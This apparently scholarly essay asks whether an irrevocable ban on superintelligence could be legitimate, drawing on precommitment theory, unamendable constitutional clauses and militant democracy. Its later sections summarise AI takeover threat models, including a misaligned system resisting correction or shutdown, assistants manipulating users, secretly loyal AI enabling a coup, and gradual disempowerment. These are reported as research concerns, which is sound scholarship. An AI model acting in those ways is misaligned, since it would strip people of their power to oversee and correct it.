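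Waldron's main objection, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that political precommitment seldom resembles Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses is out of his mind at the mast, and everyone, including him, knew beforehand that he would be. But when a later majority wants to change a law that an earlier majority entrenched, the usual explanation is that people honestly disagree and the balance of opinion has shifted, so there is no reason to treat the earlier opinion as the people's real view and the later one as a lapse of reason. Waldron holds, in *Waldron on Democracy*, that when people disagree about something they must decide together, each has a right to take part on equal terms. Real panics happen, but he thinks they pass quickly, so a compulsory delay would deal with them without taking the decision away from the majority.

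Kis thinks this argument proves too much. Waldron also objects that judges interpreting a constitution use their own judgment, while Ulysses's crew followed instructions. But elected legislators use their own judgment too, and Waldron approves of legislatures. Kis would keep the idea of precommitment but drop the assumption that people bind themselves against future madness. Sane people who disagree about everything else might still bind themselves in advance to the procedure most likely to reach correct decisions. He argues that an elected assembly is more likely to reach them than a series of referendums, because its members have more time and reason to inform themselves.

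Kis's argument would support a slow and well-informed procedure for lifting a superintelligence ban, with expert evidence and perhaps more than one vote, but not a ban that no procedure could lift. He trusts a procedure because it makes good use of information, and such a ban would lock in the answer people reached in 2026, however much anyone learned later.

Elster himself came to accept much of this criticism. In 1979 he had suggested that regular elections might let voters bind themselves against their own impulsiveness, though even then he denied that any generation had a legitimate right to bind its successors. Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster calls this too stark, but closer to the truth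 than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

The book's reason for the change is that a person has a part that plans for the long term and can restrain the rest, but society "has neither an ego nor an id", so no group within it can claim to be its better self. Elster also warns that a constitution flexible enough that it cannot become a suicide pact may be too flexible to prevent a suicide. Anyone drafting a superintelligence ban faces the same dilemma, and an error in either direction could do great harm.

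Seip's remark fits the current bills fairly well. Sobel and Sanders weren't planning to build a superintelligence themselves; they want to stop companies from building one, though ControlAI's draft would also bind the British state. This isn't sinister, since most criminal law restrains people other than those who wrote it. But the bills have to be justified in the way commands to other people ordinarily are, because Ulysses's special justification was that he was binding himself.

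### The Russian nobleman

Even if a people were like a single person, it would still be unclear whether its earlier decisions had authority over its later ones, because the same doubt arises about individuals. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he may say later. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

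Parfit contrasts the nobleman with Ulysses, and with a smoker who asks a friend to refuse her cigarettes. Temptation or addiction clouds their later judgment, whereas the nobleman at fifty is calm and competent and has changed his mind. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him. His wife can therefore keep refusing him only if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else, a young man who no longer exists and of whom her husband is merely a "later self". Parfit finds this thought intelligible because, on his view, a person's identity over time consists in memories, intentions and character traits that can weaken by degrees.

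However, the same way of thinking creates a problem for the young man. Parfit says it is plausible that a person can bind only his present self, just as he can bind only himself and not his neighbour. If the middle-aged landowner is in effect someone else, the young socialist was giving away another man's estate, and if he is the same man, he may change his mind. The wife's loyalty is admirable either way, and it may well be better for the peasants to have the land, but that would be a matter of justice to them, not of the authority of a youthful promise.

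Parfit notes that most people already think their commitments do not bind their children. A ban on superintelligence would last for several generations, so it would have to rely on something other than a promise.

### Would a ban meet the conditions?

A permanent ban is a promise to oneself only for the people who chose it, and over time they become a smaller share of those it binds. Somebody who is 18 in 2026 and supports a ban will be 72 in 2080, and if she resents it then, it will still be partly her own doing. Her neighbour who opposed it never bound himself. Schelling asks whether a majority may outlaw cigarettes to discipline itself rather than to stop others from smoking. Such a law would be a precommitment for the smokers who voted for it and a command to everyone else. By 2150, almost nobody subject to the superintelligence ban would have had any part in making it.

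People alive now can foresee how their judgment might lapse. A company that would like to stop developing superintelligence may continue because it expects its competitors to, and a government may fear that a rival state will build it first. The rewards look larger as superintelligence gets closer, so it makes sense to agree on limits beforehand. Such competition is a temptation like the Sirens' song. It also weakens Waldron's point about delay, because a race between states can last much longer than a panic.

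Unlike Ulysses hearing the Sirens, every competitor in a race may be thinking clearly, and the trouble comes from the combination of their choices. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. A ban on racing is strategic, since each party accepts limits to influence what the others do, whereas Ulysses's ropes only had to hold Ulysses. The ban is therefore closer to a contract than to a vow, and easier to justify among the parties, because each gets the others' restraint in return for its own. But people born in 2150 could not be parties to a bargain struck in 2026, although they might have good reasons to strike a similar one.

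It is much harder to say what lapse the present generation foresees in the people of 2150. They might be greedy or reckless, as people are now. They might also have learned to build a superintelligence safely, in which case their wish to lift the ban would reflect better judgment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They could trust the earlier one because he had told them exactly what the later one would say and why. An official in 2150 who heard the public demand repeal would have no such guide, since the demand would sound much the same whether voters had found a safe way to build a superintelligence or had become reckless.

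The story would fit one kind of lapse almost literally, since AI systems somewhat below the banned level might become persuasive enough to talk voters into repeal. ControlAI's draft already treats manipulating people as a dangerous skill. If there were evidence of such manipulation, later officials would have good grounds to distrust a vote for repeal, much as a doctor has grounds to act on a directive when her patient is manic. But they would need that evidence, because a wish to lift the ban would not by itself show that anyone had manipulated the voters, just as a doctor may not assume that a patient is manic merely because he refuses treatment.

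It is debatable whether the present is a clear-headed moment. A patient writes her directive while she is well and after experiencing earlier episodes. Today's legislators would be acting in the middle of the race, before anybody has seen a superintelligence, on forecasts that experts dispute. If they are acting out of alarm, Schelling's fear that the wrong self will commit first could apply to them. But the financial and military temptations will probably be stronger later, so the present may be the calmest time for some decades. That is a fair reason to decide now, but not to decide for people in 2150, because a generation that is calmer than its immediate successors may still know far less than people a century later.

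An irrevocable ban most obviously lacks a time limit. The crew were to untie Ulysses once they had passed the island, and a psychiatric directive applies only during an episode. If the crew had kept him tied to the mast all the way home to Ithaca, they would have been holding him prisoner. Similarly, a ban that outlasted the danger could no longer draw its authority from that danger. The Future of Life Institute's statement does include something like an end point, in its conditions of scientific consensus and public support. MIRI's leaders, too, want a ban only until people are better able to handle the technology.

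Finding a trustworthy enforcer is difficult for any constitution. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, given that powerful politicians have to choose to obey the rules that constrain them. Elster observes that no one outside a society can hold it to its commitments, apart from a few international bodies that can penalize a breach. The governments that would enforce a superintelligence ban are among those most likely to want a superintelligence for themselves.

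An enforcer who reliably obeys instructions may also obey them when he should not. Waldron gives the example of a drinker whose friend is holding her car keys at a party when her baby falls ill. The friend has to judge whether she would have wanted him to refuse to return them. If officials in 2150 faced an epidemic that they thought only a superintelligence could stop, they would similarly have to judge what the legislators of 2026 would have wanted. Letting them make that judgment would give them power over the ban. An irrevocable ban would require them to let people die, whatever the legislators would have wanted.

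### Can a people be one agent?

A defender of permanent bans could reply that the people of 2026 and the people of 2150 are a single people. Britain remains the same country after every Briton has been replaced, and it still owes its debts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that members of a political community can regard its acts as their own, even acts they voted against, as a player shares in his team's defeat. Rubenfeld's idea that a nation lives by commitments it made long ago strengthens this reply. If the reply succeeds, the ban would be the British people's own precommitment.

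The reply has some force over short periods. Institutions last, generations overlap, and a country that dropped its commitments at every election could not do much. But Parfit compares persons with nations because a nation's survival is clearly a matter of degree. Historians can speak of medieval England and post-imperial England as though they were successive countries, and no hidden fact makes them wrong. Britons in 2150 will be as distant from 2026 as people now are from 1902. No woman could vote in a parliamentary election then, and few British women today would accept that a promise Britain made that year was their own.

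Even if the connection were perfect, it would not make a ban irrevocable. A single agent that survives from 2026 to 2150 can learn and change its mind, as the nobleman could if he was the same man throughout. On Schelling's account of promises, an agent that has promised only itself can also release itself. The defender would still have to show that the later people's judgment was clouded, and the idea of a lasting people does not help show that.

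The living could, however, promise their descendants not to build a superintelligence, and that promise would need no such theory. Parfit's view allows this, because a person who can bind only his present self can still promise to help somebody else's later selves. The promise would restrain only the people who made it and, unlike a vow to oneself, would have someone to receive it. Nobody could release the promisers while the descendants were unborn. Once the descendants had grown up, they could release any promisers still alive and decide for themselves whether to make a similar promise to their own children.

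## May a constitution place a rule beyond amendment?

A legislature usually cannot stop its successors from repealing a statute, but the makers of a constitution can protect a rule from repeal by an ordinary majority. In many countries they have gone further and included clauses that forbid any amendment to certain rules. Supporters of an irrevocable ban on superintelligence could cite these clauses as precedents, because most constitutional lawyers now regard them as valid.

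### Ways of making a constitution hard to change

Constitutions most commonly protect their rules by requiring a supermajority to change them. Amending Germany's Basic Law requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Germany has amended it more than sixty times since 1949.

Other constitutions add a delay. In Greece an amendment has to pass in two successive parliaments, with a general election in between, and it needs at least 180 of the 300 MPs in one of them. A proposal for the constitution to regulate AI is now going through this procedure. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced it in February 2026, along with proposals to end permanent tenure for civil servants and require a permanent fiscal balance. None won 180 votes this year, so each will need 180 in the next parliament. Mareta (2026), in *Greece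 is revising its constitution*, objects that the governing party is writing its political programme into the constitution, though the intervening election gives voters a chance to stop it.

Referendums leave the final decision to the voters. In Australia, an amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states, and voters have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them.

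Some constitutions have barred amendments for a fixed period. The French constitution of 1791 allowed none for ten years, and after that required the approval of three successive legislatures and a special assembly, according to Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017). That constitution collapsed in 1792. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress stop the import of slaves, and Congress outlawed the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. It also bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. This protection has no end date, so Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people.

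Germany's unamendable clause, Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect the division of Germany into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people.

Judges have sometimes found limits on amendment that the constitution's text does not state. In *Kesavananda* (1973), India's Supreme Court held, seven to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its "basic structure". One judge quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had argued that an amending body cannot change the "fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". In 2015 the court used the doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians a say in choosing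 judges. Macfarlane, in *The Unconstitutionality of Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, notes that implied limits are more controversial than written ones. One reason is that judges decide both what the limits are and whether an amendment has crossed them.

Unamendable clauses have become more common. Roznai reports that 17 per cent of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 had at least one, as did 27 per cent of those enacted between 1945 and 1988 and 53 per cent of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. But a clause lasts only as long as the constitution that contains it. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a national constitution written since 1789 had an expected lifespan of about 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Some, including the American one, have lasted far longer.

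Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions which are easier to amend tend to last longer. If rigidity is part of why others fail, an unamendable ban on superintelligence could end sooner than an amendable one, because opponents who cannot amend a constitution have more reason to replace it. The ban would then lapse during a constitutional crisis, when a government would be least able to control dangerous research.

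### The people and their delegates

It isn't obvious why an unamendable clause should bind anyone. The people who wrote it had the power to make constitutional law, but so do those who later amend the constitution, and when two laws of equal rank conflict, lawyers normally follow the later one.

Roznai replies that the two powers are unequal. He draws on a distinction from the French Revolution between the people's power to make a constitution, which he calls primary constituent power, and the power to amend it, which he calls secondary. A parliament that amends the constitution uses authority delegated by the people. Roznai compares it to a trustee, who manages property for somebody else and has to follow the terms of the trust. If the people told parliament to leave a clause alone, an amendment to that clause exceeds parliament's authority, much as a statute does when it violates the constitution.

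On this theory the clause binds only the body to which the people have delegated the power to amend. The people themselves can still make a new constitution without the clause, and Roznai says that unamendable clauses "invite" them to do so when they want the protected rule changed. They could therefore lift an unamendable ban on superintelligence, but they would have to replace the whole constitution to change one rule about technology.

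The theory also makes an unamendable ban harder to create. Roznai argues that an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, because only the people's primary power can limit the amending power. Congress and three-quarters of the states could add a superintelligence ban to the US Constitution. But later amenders would have the same authority, so they could disregard a clause saying that the ban may never be amended.

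Americans nearly faced this problem over slavery. In March 1861, with southern states already seceding, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have ruled out any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery within a state. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless. In 1865 the country instead adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Roznai thinks that even if enough states had ratified the Corwin Amendment, a later amendment could have overridden it, though he acknowledges that others argue the opposite.

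Supporters of the Corwin Amendment were willing to permanently protect slavery, a terrible wrong, to settle a political crisis. People who want to ban superintelligence have much better motives, but anyone who tries to make a rule permanent is likely to feel sure that it is right. A generation that claims this power for a good cause therefore has to consider how other generations would use it.

Roznai's critics doubt that the people's freedom to start again is enough. The legal scholar Richard Albert argues in *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2010) that unamendable clauses deny citizens the basic democratic right to change their own constitution. He would let founders mark their deepest commitments by making them exceptionally hard, but not impossible, to amend. James McClellan, whom Roznai quotes, held that Americans may use the amendment procedure "to make fools of themselves" and even to abolish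 their form of government. Roznai agrees that they may do so, but not by amendment.

That answer is least convincing where voters approve amendments themselves. If Australians voted by a large majority to lift an unamendable ban, it would be odd to say they had acted only as delegates of the Australian people.

Another difficulty is that many constitutions did not come from the people. Roznai mentions that foreign powers imposed or shaped those of Japan and Germany after 1945, and that Chile became a democracy in the early 1990s through amendments to its dictatorship's constitution. If amenders are always subordinate to a constitution's makers, elected Chilean reformers would have been the delegates of a military regime. Roznai might say that the Chilean people had never exercised their primary power, but then somebody would have to check how a constitution was made before his theory could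 give an unamendable clause any authority.

### The Honduran re-election ban

In defending unamendable clauses, Roznai also assumes that the people have a practical way to make a new constitution. Germany's Basic Law provides for this in Article 146, under which it lapses on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The Honduran constitution of 1982 had no comparable provision.

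Honduras's constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, explains that Article 374 made the limit unamendable, and Article 239 removed from office anyone who tried to change it and disqualified them for ten years. The penal code added five to ten years in prison for promoting re-election.

President Manuel Zelaya, who took office in 2006, wanted a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. Under Roznai's theory, the people were free to do this. Courts ruled that even a non-binding public vote on the idea would be illegal, but he kept preparing for it. In June 2009 soldiers forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. Congress then declared that he had lost his office by violating Article 239, although he had never admitted wanting to change the term limit. Landau, who advised the country's truth commission, concludes that Zelaya, Congress and the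 army all broke the constitution. Marsteintredet (2015) reports in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* that the commission recommended removing the unamendable clauses because they seemed to prevent anyone from replacing the constitution.

In 2012, on the initiative of the governing National Party, the Honduran Congress replaced four of the five members of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. On 22 April 2015, after complaints from a former president and legislators of the same party, the chamber unanimously set aside the re-election ban and the clause that protected it. The judges relied partly on human rights, including free speech and voters' freedom of choice. They also reasoned that the ban had once been good for democracy but was no longer necessary because the country's democracy had become stable.

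Landau finds the Honduran judges' legal analysis strikingly weak. Courts elsewhere had struck down amendments that threatened a constitution's basic principles, but the Honduran judges set aside part of the original constitution. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) write in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* that the German constitutional court suggested in 1951 that even original provisions might be void, but has never held that one was. They expect more cases like the Honduran one.

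President Juan Orlando Hernández ran for a second term in 2017, and the disputed election led to deadly violence. Hondurans still disagree about the ruling. Mejía Rivera argues in *La ilegitimidad de la reelección presidencial* (2026) that the judges usurped the people's sovereignty. Maribel Espinoza, a former member of Congress, says that only a popular vote could permit re-election, according to La Prensa's *Maribel Espinoza recuerda a políticos que la reelección está prohibida en Honduras* (2026).

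An unamendable superintelligence ban could end in the same way. Judges friendly to a government that wanted superintelligence could rule that the ban had made sense in the 2020s but that progress in safety research had made it unnecessary. They might be right about the research, but voters would have had no part in the decision. A clause meant to keep temporary majorities from deciding the question would have let whoever controlled the court decide it.

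### Is a ban on a technology constitutional in kind?

Roznai reports that even Albert, who generally opposes unamendable rules, has come to think Americans must treat the democratic rights in the First Amendment as unamendable if their Constitution is to remain coherent. Most of the unamendable clauses that scholars defend similarly protect basic rights or the form of government.

Clauses that protect a policy have a poorer record. Portugal's post-revolutionary constitution of 1976 made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 legislators amended the protecting clause itself and dropped the principle, and nobody asked the courts to review the change. Roznai regards such manoeuvres as a kind of fraud on the constitution. On his view, the Portuguese should have kept the principle or written a whole new constitution, even though collective ownership had lost its support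 within 13 years.

Some countries ban specific technologies in their constitutional law. Switzerland's constitution prohibits human cloning, and an Austrian constitutional law of 1999 prohibits nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations. Switzerland can lift its ban with a majority of both voters and cantons, and Austria with a two-thirds vote in parliament. These are good precedents for a constitutional ban on superintelligence, but not for an unamendable one.

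Supporters of an unamendable ban would have to show that it protects the form of government. ControlAI's definition helps them because it depends on a system's ability to override the state, and a constitution determines who holds public power. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no amendment could turn a republic into a monarchy, and a machine that took over the government would be a more drastic change than that. Roznai, too, holds that nobody may use the amending power to destroy the constitution. On this view, the ban would protect the same principle as Article 20 of the Basic Law, that public authority comes from the people. It would belong with other measures for defending democracy, such as bans on anti-democratic parties. It would not matter that the ban mostly restrained private companies, since the Thirteenth Amendment also forbids private people to hold slaves.

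However, the ban protects self-government only if a superintelligence would threaten it, and that depends on how people build one and how well they can control it. Suppose engineers in 2100 could make a superintelligence that reliably obeyed elected governments. The ban would no longer protect self-government, but it would still be unamendable. An unamendable guarantee of human dignity doesn't carry this risk, because no engineering discovery could make human dignity obsolete.

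Definitions also go out of date. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban. If so, Congress could correct a statute fairly quickly, but the same mistake in an unamendable clause would stay until judges found a way to read the words differently. Roznai thinks that when an amendment deals with something ordinarily left to legislation, its drafters may have put it in the constitution only to keep courts from reviewing it. A clause that listed forbidden lines of research would invite that suspicion.

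A defender could answer that accepted clauses also rest on beliefs about the world. The Honduran term limit, for example, reflected a belief that presidents who could seek re-election would cling to power. This answer is correct, so the difference is one of degree. But Latin Americans had watched presidents cling to power for well over a century, while nobody has yet governed alongside a superintelligence.

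An unamendable clause would be easier to defend if it named what it protected and left out the technology. It might provide that ultimate public authority must always remain with human beings, and leave legislators to decide which machines endangered that. An ordinary statute could then ban superintelligence for as long as it seemed dangerous, and a later parliament could, without amending the constitution, permit one that people knew how to control. Such a clause would give judges considerable power, because they would have to decide whether a particular system threatened human rule. It would also protect people less than an unamendable ban would. If a parliament wrongly believed that it could control a superintelligence and allowed a company to build one, a court might have no chance to enforce the clause afterwards.

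## Can protecting self-government justify a ban that voters cannot lift?

A majority that votes to abolish elections decides for every later majority too, because nobody will be able to vote to bring elections back. Many democrats think that no majority has a right to do this, however large it is. Supporters of an irrevocable ban on superintelligence could build on that principle:

1. A majority has no right to abolish the conditions under which later majorities decide.
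2. Building a superintelligence would abolish those conditions.
3. So no majority has a right to permit one.
4. A ban that voters cannot lift therefore takes away only a choice they never had a right to make.

This argument avoids the main weakness of the comparison with Ulysses because it doesn't require the people of 2026 and 2150 to be the same people, or later voters to have lost their judgment. Even calm, well-informed voters in 2150 would have no more right to end self-government than anybody has now. If the first two claims are true, it is hard to see what complaint later generations could have. Political theorists have argued over the first claim since the 1930s, and the second is newer and much less certain.

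### The freedom to give up freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended people's right to live as they like if they harm nobody else, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. He argued that we leave a man's choices to him for the sake of his freedom, and that a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom in a single act. Mill concluded that freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free".

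The case against a majority that abolishes democracy is stronger still, because Mill's slave gives away only his own freedom, while the majority also gives away the freedom of the minority and of everyone born later. Mill's reasoning also helps explain why an irrevocable ban would not be a kind of slavery. He accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to give up particular freedoms, and a people that could never build a superintelligence would still govern itself in everything else. But he doubted that any commitment, except perhaps one about money, should leave people no liberty at all to withdraw.

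Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who had emigrated after Hitler took power, named the doctrine of militant democracy in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). The doctrine holds that a democracy may restrict choices that would destroy democracy itself. Loewenstein regarded fascism as a technique for gaining power rather than a set of ideas, and thought it succeeded because democracies gave fascists free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament. He found the German republic's defences almost comic. The republic outlawed political uniforms for less than two months in 1932, and could not enforce even that ban.

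In the second part of *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*, Karl Loewenstein surveys the laws that European democracies had passed against fascism, such as penalties for disparaging democratic institutions and limits on officials' political activity. He also recommends a special political police, and is willing to call the result "authoritarian" democracy. However, he compares these measures to the suspension of rights in wartime and defends them as temporary, and he wanted leaders to remain answerable to the people throughout. His articles would support emergency powers against a company about to build a superintelligence, but they offer little support for a rule meant to be permanent.

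### Three German rulings

West Germany wrote militant democracy into the Basic Law, which lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The Spectator (1952) reported that under this constitution a dictatorship could never be lawful, even if parliament approved it unanimously. The court has ruled on three attempts to ban a party outright, and its test for a ban has become more demanding.

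In the first case, the Federal Constitutional Court (1952) dissolved the Socialist Reich Party, whose leaders were mostly former Nazis. The court looked at the behaviour of the party's adherents as well as its stated aims, because modern revolutionaries hide what they intend, as Hitler did when he swore loyalty to the constitution he later destroyed. The judges also explained that the Basic Law leaves party bans to a court because the Nazis had used their control of the government to suppress every other party, and a government that could ban its rivals might do so again.

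Four years later the court banned the Communist Party. Humanistische Union's *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* quotes the court's test, under which a party must not only reject the constitution's highest principles but also take an actively combative, aggressive stance towards the existing order. The court could ban a party that had no prospect of success. Yet in its order to confiscate the Communist Party's assets, the Federal Constitutional Court (1956) acknowledged that the authorities might one day readmit a Communist party to prepare for German reunification.

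The third case concerned the far-right National Democratic Party. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the court found that the party wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically to do so. It nevertheless refused to ban the party, because there were no "specific and weighty" indications that it might succeed. The party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament. The judges deliberately departed from the 1956 ruling on this point, according to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany*. Under the new test, which the court calls potentiality, a party's success must at least appear possible, though it need not be likely.

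The 2017 judgment states the argument's first claim almost exactly when it says that the Basic Law does not guarantee "the freedom to abolish the conditions for freedom and democracy". The potentiality test would also suit supporters of a superintelligence ban, since they could act on a serious possibility without waiting for proof. But a party that wants a dictatorship would end democracy if it got its way, whereas a company that wants a superintelligence usually wants something else, such as profit or a cure for cancer, so supporters of the ban would have to show that the company's success would end democracy anyway.

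The test also depends on facts that change. The judges said there was currently no sign that the National Democrats would succeed, which left room for another application to ban the party if it grew. In 2024 the court excluded the same party, by then renamed, from state funding for six years. If judges treated superintelligence this way, they would uphold a ban as long as the evidence of danger lasted and review that evidence when somebody brought a new case.

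### Who decides what threatens democracy?

In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the American political theorist Alexander Kirshner defends a doctrine that Cato Unbound's *Antidemocratic Participation Revisited* (2020) describes as softer than Loewenstein's, because Kirshner thinks that even antidemocrats have a right to take part in politics. A democracy may restrict them only as far as it must to protect other people's right to take part, and it still has obligations to those it restricts. By this standard, a superintelligence ban is fairly mild. A researcher who wants to build a superintelligence would lose the freedom to do so, but could still vote, publish articles against the ban and stand for parliament. On Kirshner's view, she would have grounds to complain if the ban lasted longer than the threat.

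The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* discusses the work of Bastiaan Rijpkema, a Dutch legal philosopher who sees the revocability of decisions as democracy's distinctive feature. In his view, voters may therefore decide anything except to give up their power to correct mistakes. This is probably the best defence of the first claim, but it is awkward for an irrevocable ban, since voters could not correct that either. A defender can reply that the ban would take one decision away from voters to protect all the others. That reply is fair if superintelligence really would take away all the others, but otherwise the ban would be the only decision that voters could not undo.

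Many critics reject militant democracy altogether. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a democracy that defends itself against the will of the majority has already ceased to be one. *Democratic equality and militant democracy* sets out the related objection that restricting some citizens' political rights violates the equality on which democracy rests. In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue that the decision about who democracy's enemies are cannot itself be democratic, because it determines who may take part in democratic decisions. Whoever makes it could use it against legitimate opponents.

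Such restrictions can be abused, but scholars disagree about how great the danger is. *Neo-militant Democracy and (Un)fulfilled Destination of Consolidated Democracies?* examines the six founding members of the European Union after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and rejects Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's hypothesis that the restrictions expose a democracy to authoritarian abuse. But these countries are among the world's most stable democracies, so they are a weak test of the hypothesis. In I-CONnect's *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, the American legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq point out that militant measures give a government considerable power on the assumption that it will use that power well. They think the main threat to established democracies today is slow erosion by elected governments, often through lawful steps.

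Much of this criticism does not apply to a superintelligence ban, which excludes nobody from politics. But somebody would still have to decide which machines counted as superintelligence. Those decisions would be harder to control under an irrevocable ban than under an ordinary one, because the definition would have to be irrevocable too. Otherwise a later parliament could lift the ban by redefining superintelligence so narrowly that no machine qualified. Judges or officials would therefore make the final decision. If they stretched the definition to cover a useful medical system, or read it narrowly to exempt a machine the government wanted, voters could not correct them by changing the law.

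### How a superintelligence could end self-government

Self-government here means people's shared power to decide how they will be governed and to change those decisions later. To justify an irrevocable ban, the second claim must be that any superintelligence anyone could ever build, by any method, would permanently take this power away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not count if people can still change the machines' objectives and take back authority.

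Only the part of Sanders and Casar's definition about disempowering humanity comes close to this claim, and even that part describes only what a system could do. Most armies could overthrow the governments they serve but never do. Supporters of the ban therefore need to explain how a system that could disempower humanity would come to do so, and researchers have proposed three explanations.

One threat to self-government is takeover by a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why such a system would seek power at humanity's expense. People would probably try to correct it or switch it off, so it would have a reason to stop them. It might gain power without weapons. For example, AI assistants could manipulate their users and take on increasingly important decisions until they effectively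 controlled large corporations.

Another danger is that whoever controls the system could seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might need almost nobody else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry about AI that is secretly loyal to one person. A few compromised systems could be copied into a workforce of spies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if economic growth keeps accelerating, a country or company could turn a small early lead into lasting dominance. Better technical control of AI would not prevent any of this, and might make it easier, because the AI would be doing what its owner wanted.

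The third account does not depend on a rebellious machine or a conspiracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, and the paper suggests that this dependence may matter more. A government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an outrageous order.

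As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do. The damage spreads between systems because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

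Elections might continue even as people lost control of their government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which representatives ratify recommendations from AI systems whose reasoning no human can follow. People would be free to object but would not know what to oppose. The obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend for money on a state that no longer needed them.

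The best evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, apparently because its institutions were already strong. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include the forces that make matters worse but leave out those that push back. People notice what is happening, organise and fight, so he expects trends to branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI may let a state predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger for the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, than for the later ones.

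Kulveit and colleagues also argue that all this could happen without any sudden leap in AI's abilities. If they are right, a country could fully obey a superintelligence ban and still lose its self-government to less capable AI. Their work is a good reason to keep people in positions of real influence, but banning superintelligence may not be enough to do that.

### Would every superintelligence do this?

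All three accounts depend on something going wrong. Takeover requires a misaligned system, seizure requires someone who can turn the system against everyone else, and gradual disempowerment requires institutions that fail to adapt. Each account is plausible and together they are alarming, but they do not show that every possible superintelligence would end self-government.

Someone might answer that people could never really control a being far more capable than all of humanity, whatever the law said. Ministers already rely on experts whose work they cannot check, but they can ask other experts and dismiss the ones they distrust. If people could never do the same with a superintelligence, the second claim is true and the argument for an irrevocable ban is very strong. That argument would apply even to a wise and kindly machine that voters wanted as their ruler, for the same reason that Mill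 would not let a man sell himself to a kind master. But nobody has shown that people could never keep the power to dismiss a superintelligence, and one design that reliably left them this power would make the claim false.

Supporters could instead make the weaker claim that any superintelligence might end self-government, and that no majority may take that risk. But democracies often risk their own survival, by keeping standing armies and sometimes by fighting wars they could lose. A majority presumably may not take a large risk of this kind for a small benefit, but the size of the risk depends on what people know about controlling AI, and that will change. The weaker claim supports a strict ban today, and perhaps for a long time, but it doesn't show that voters in 2150 would have no right to lift it.

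The ban could also apply only to machines that would actually end self-government. The second claim would then be true by definition, and an irrevocable ban would not take away anything later voters had a right to. But the dispute would shift to which machines those are, and whoever decided that would have the unchecked power that critics of militant democracy fear.

### Limits on enforcement
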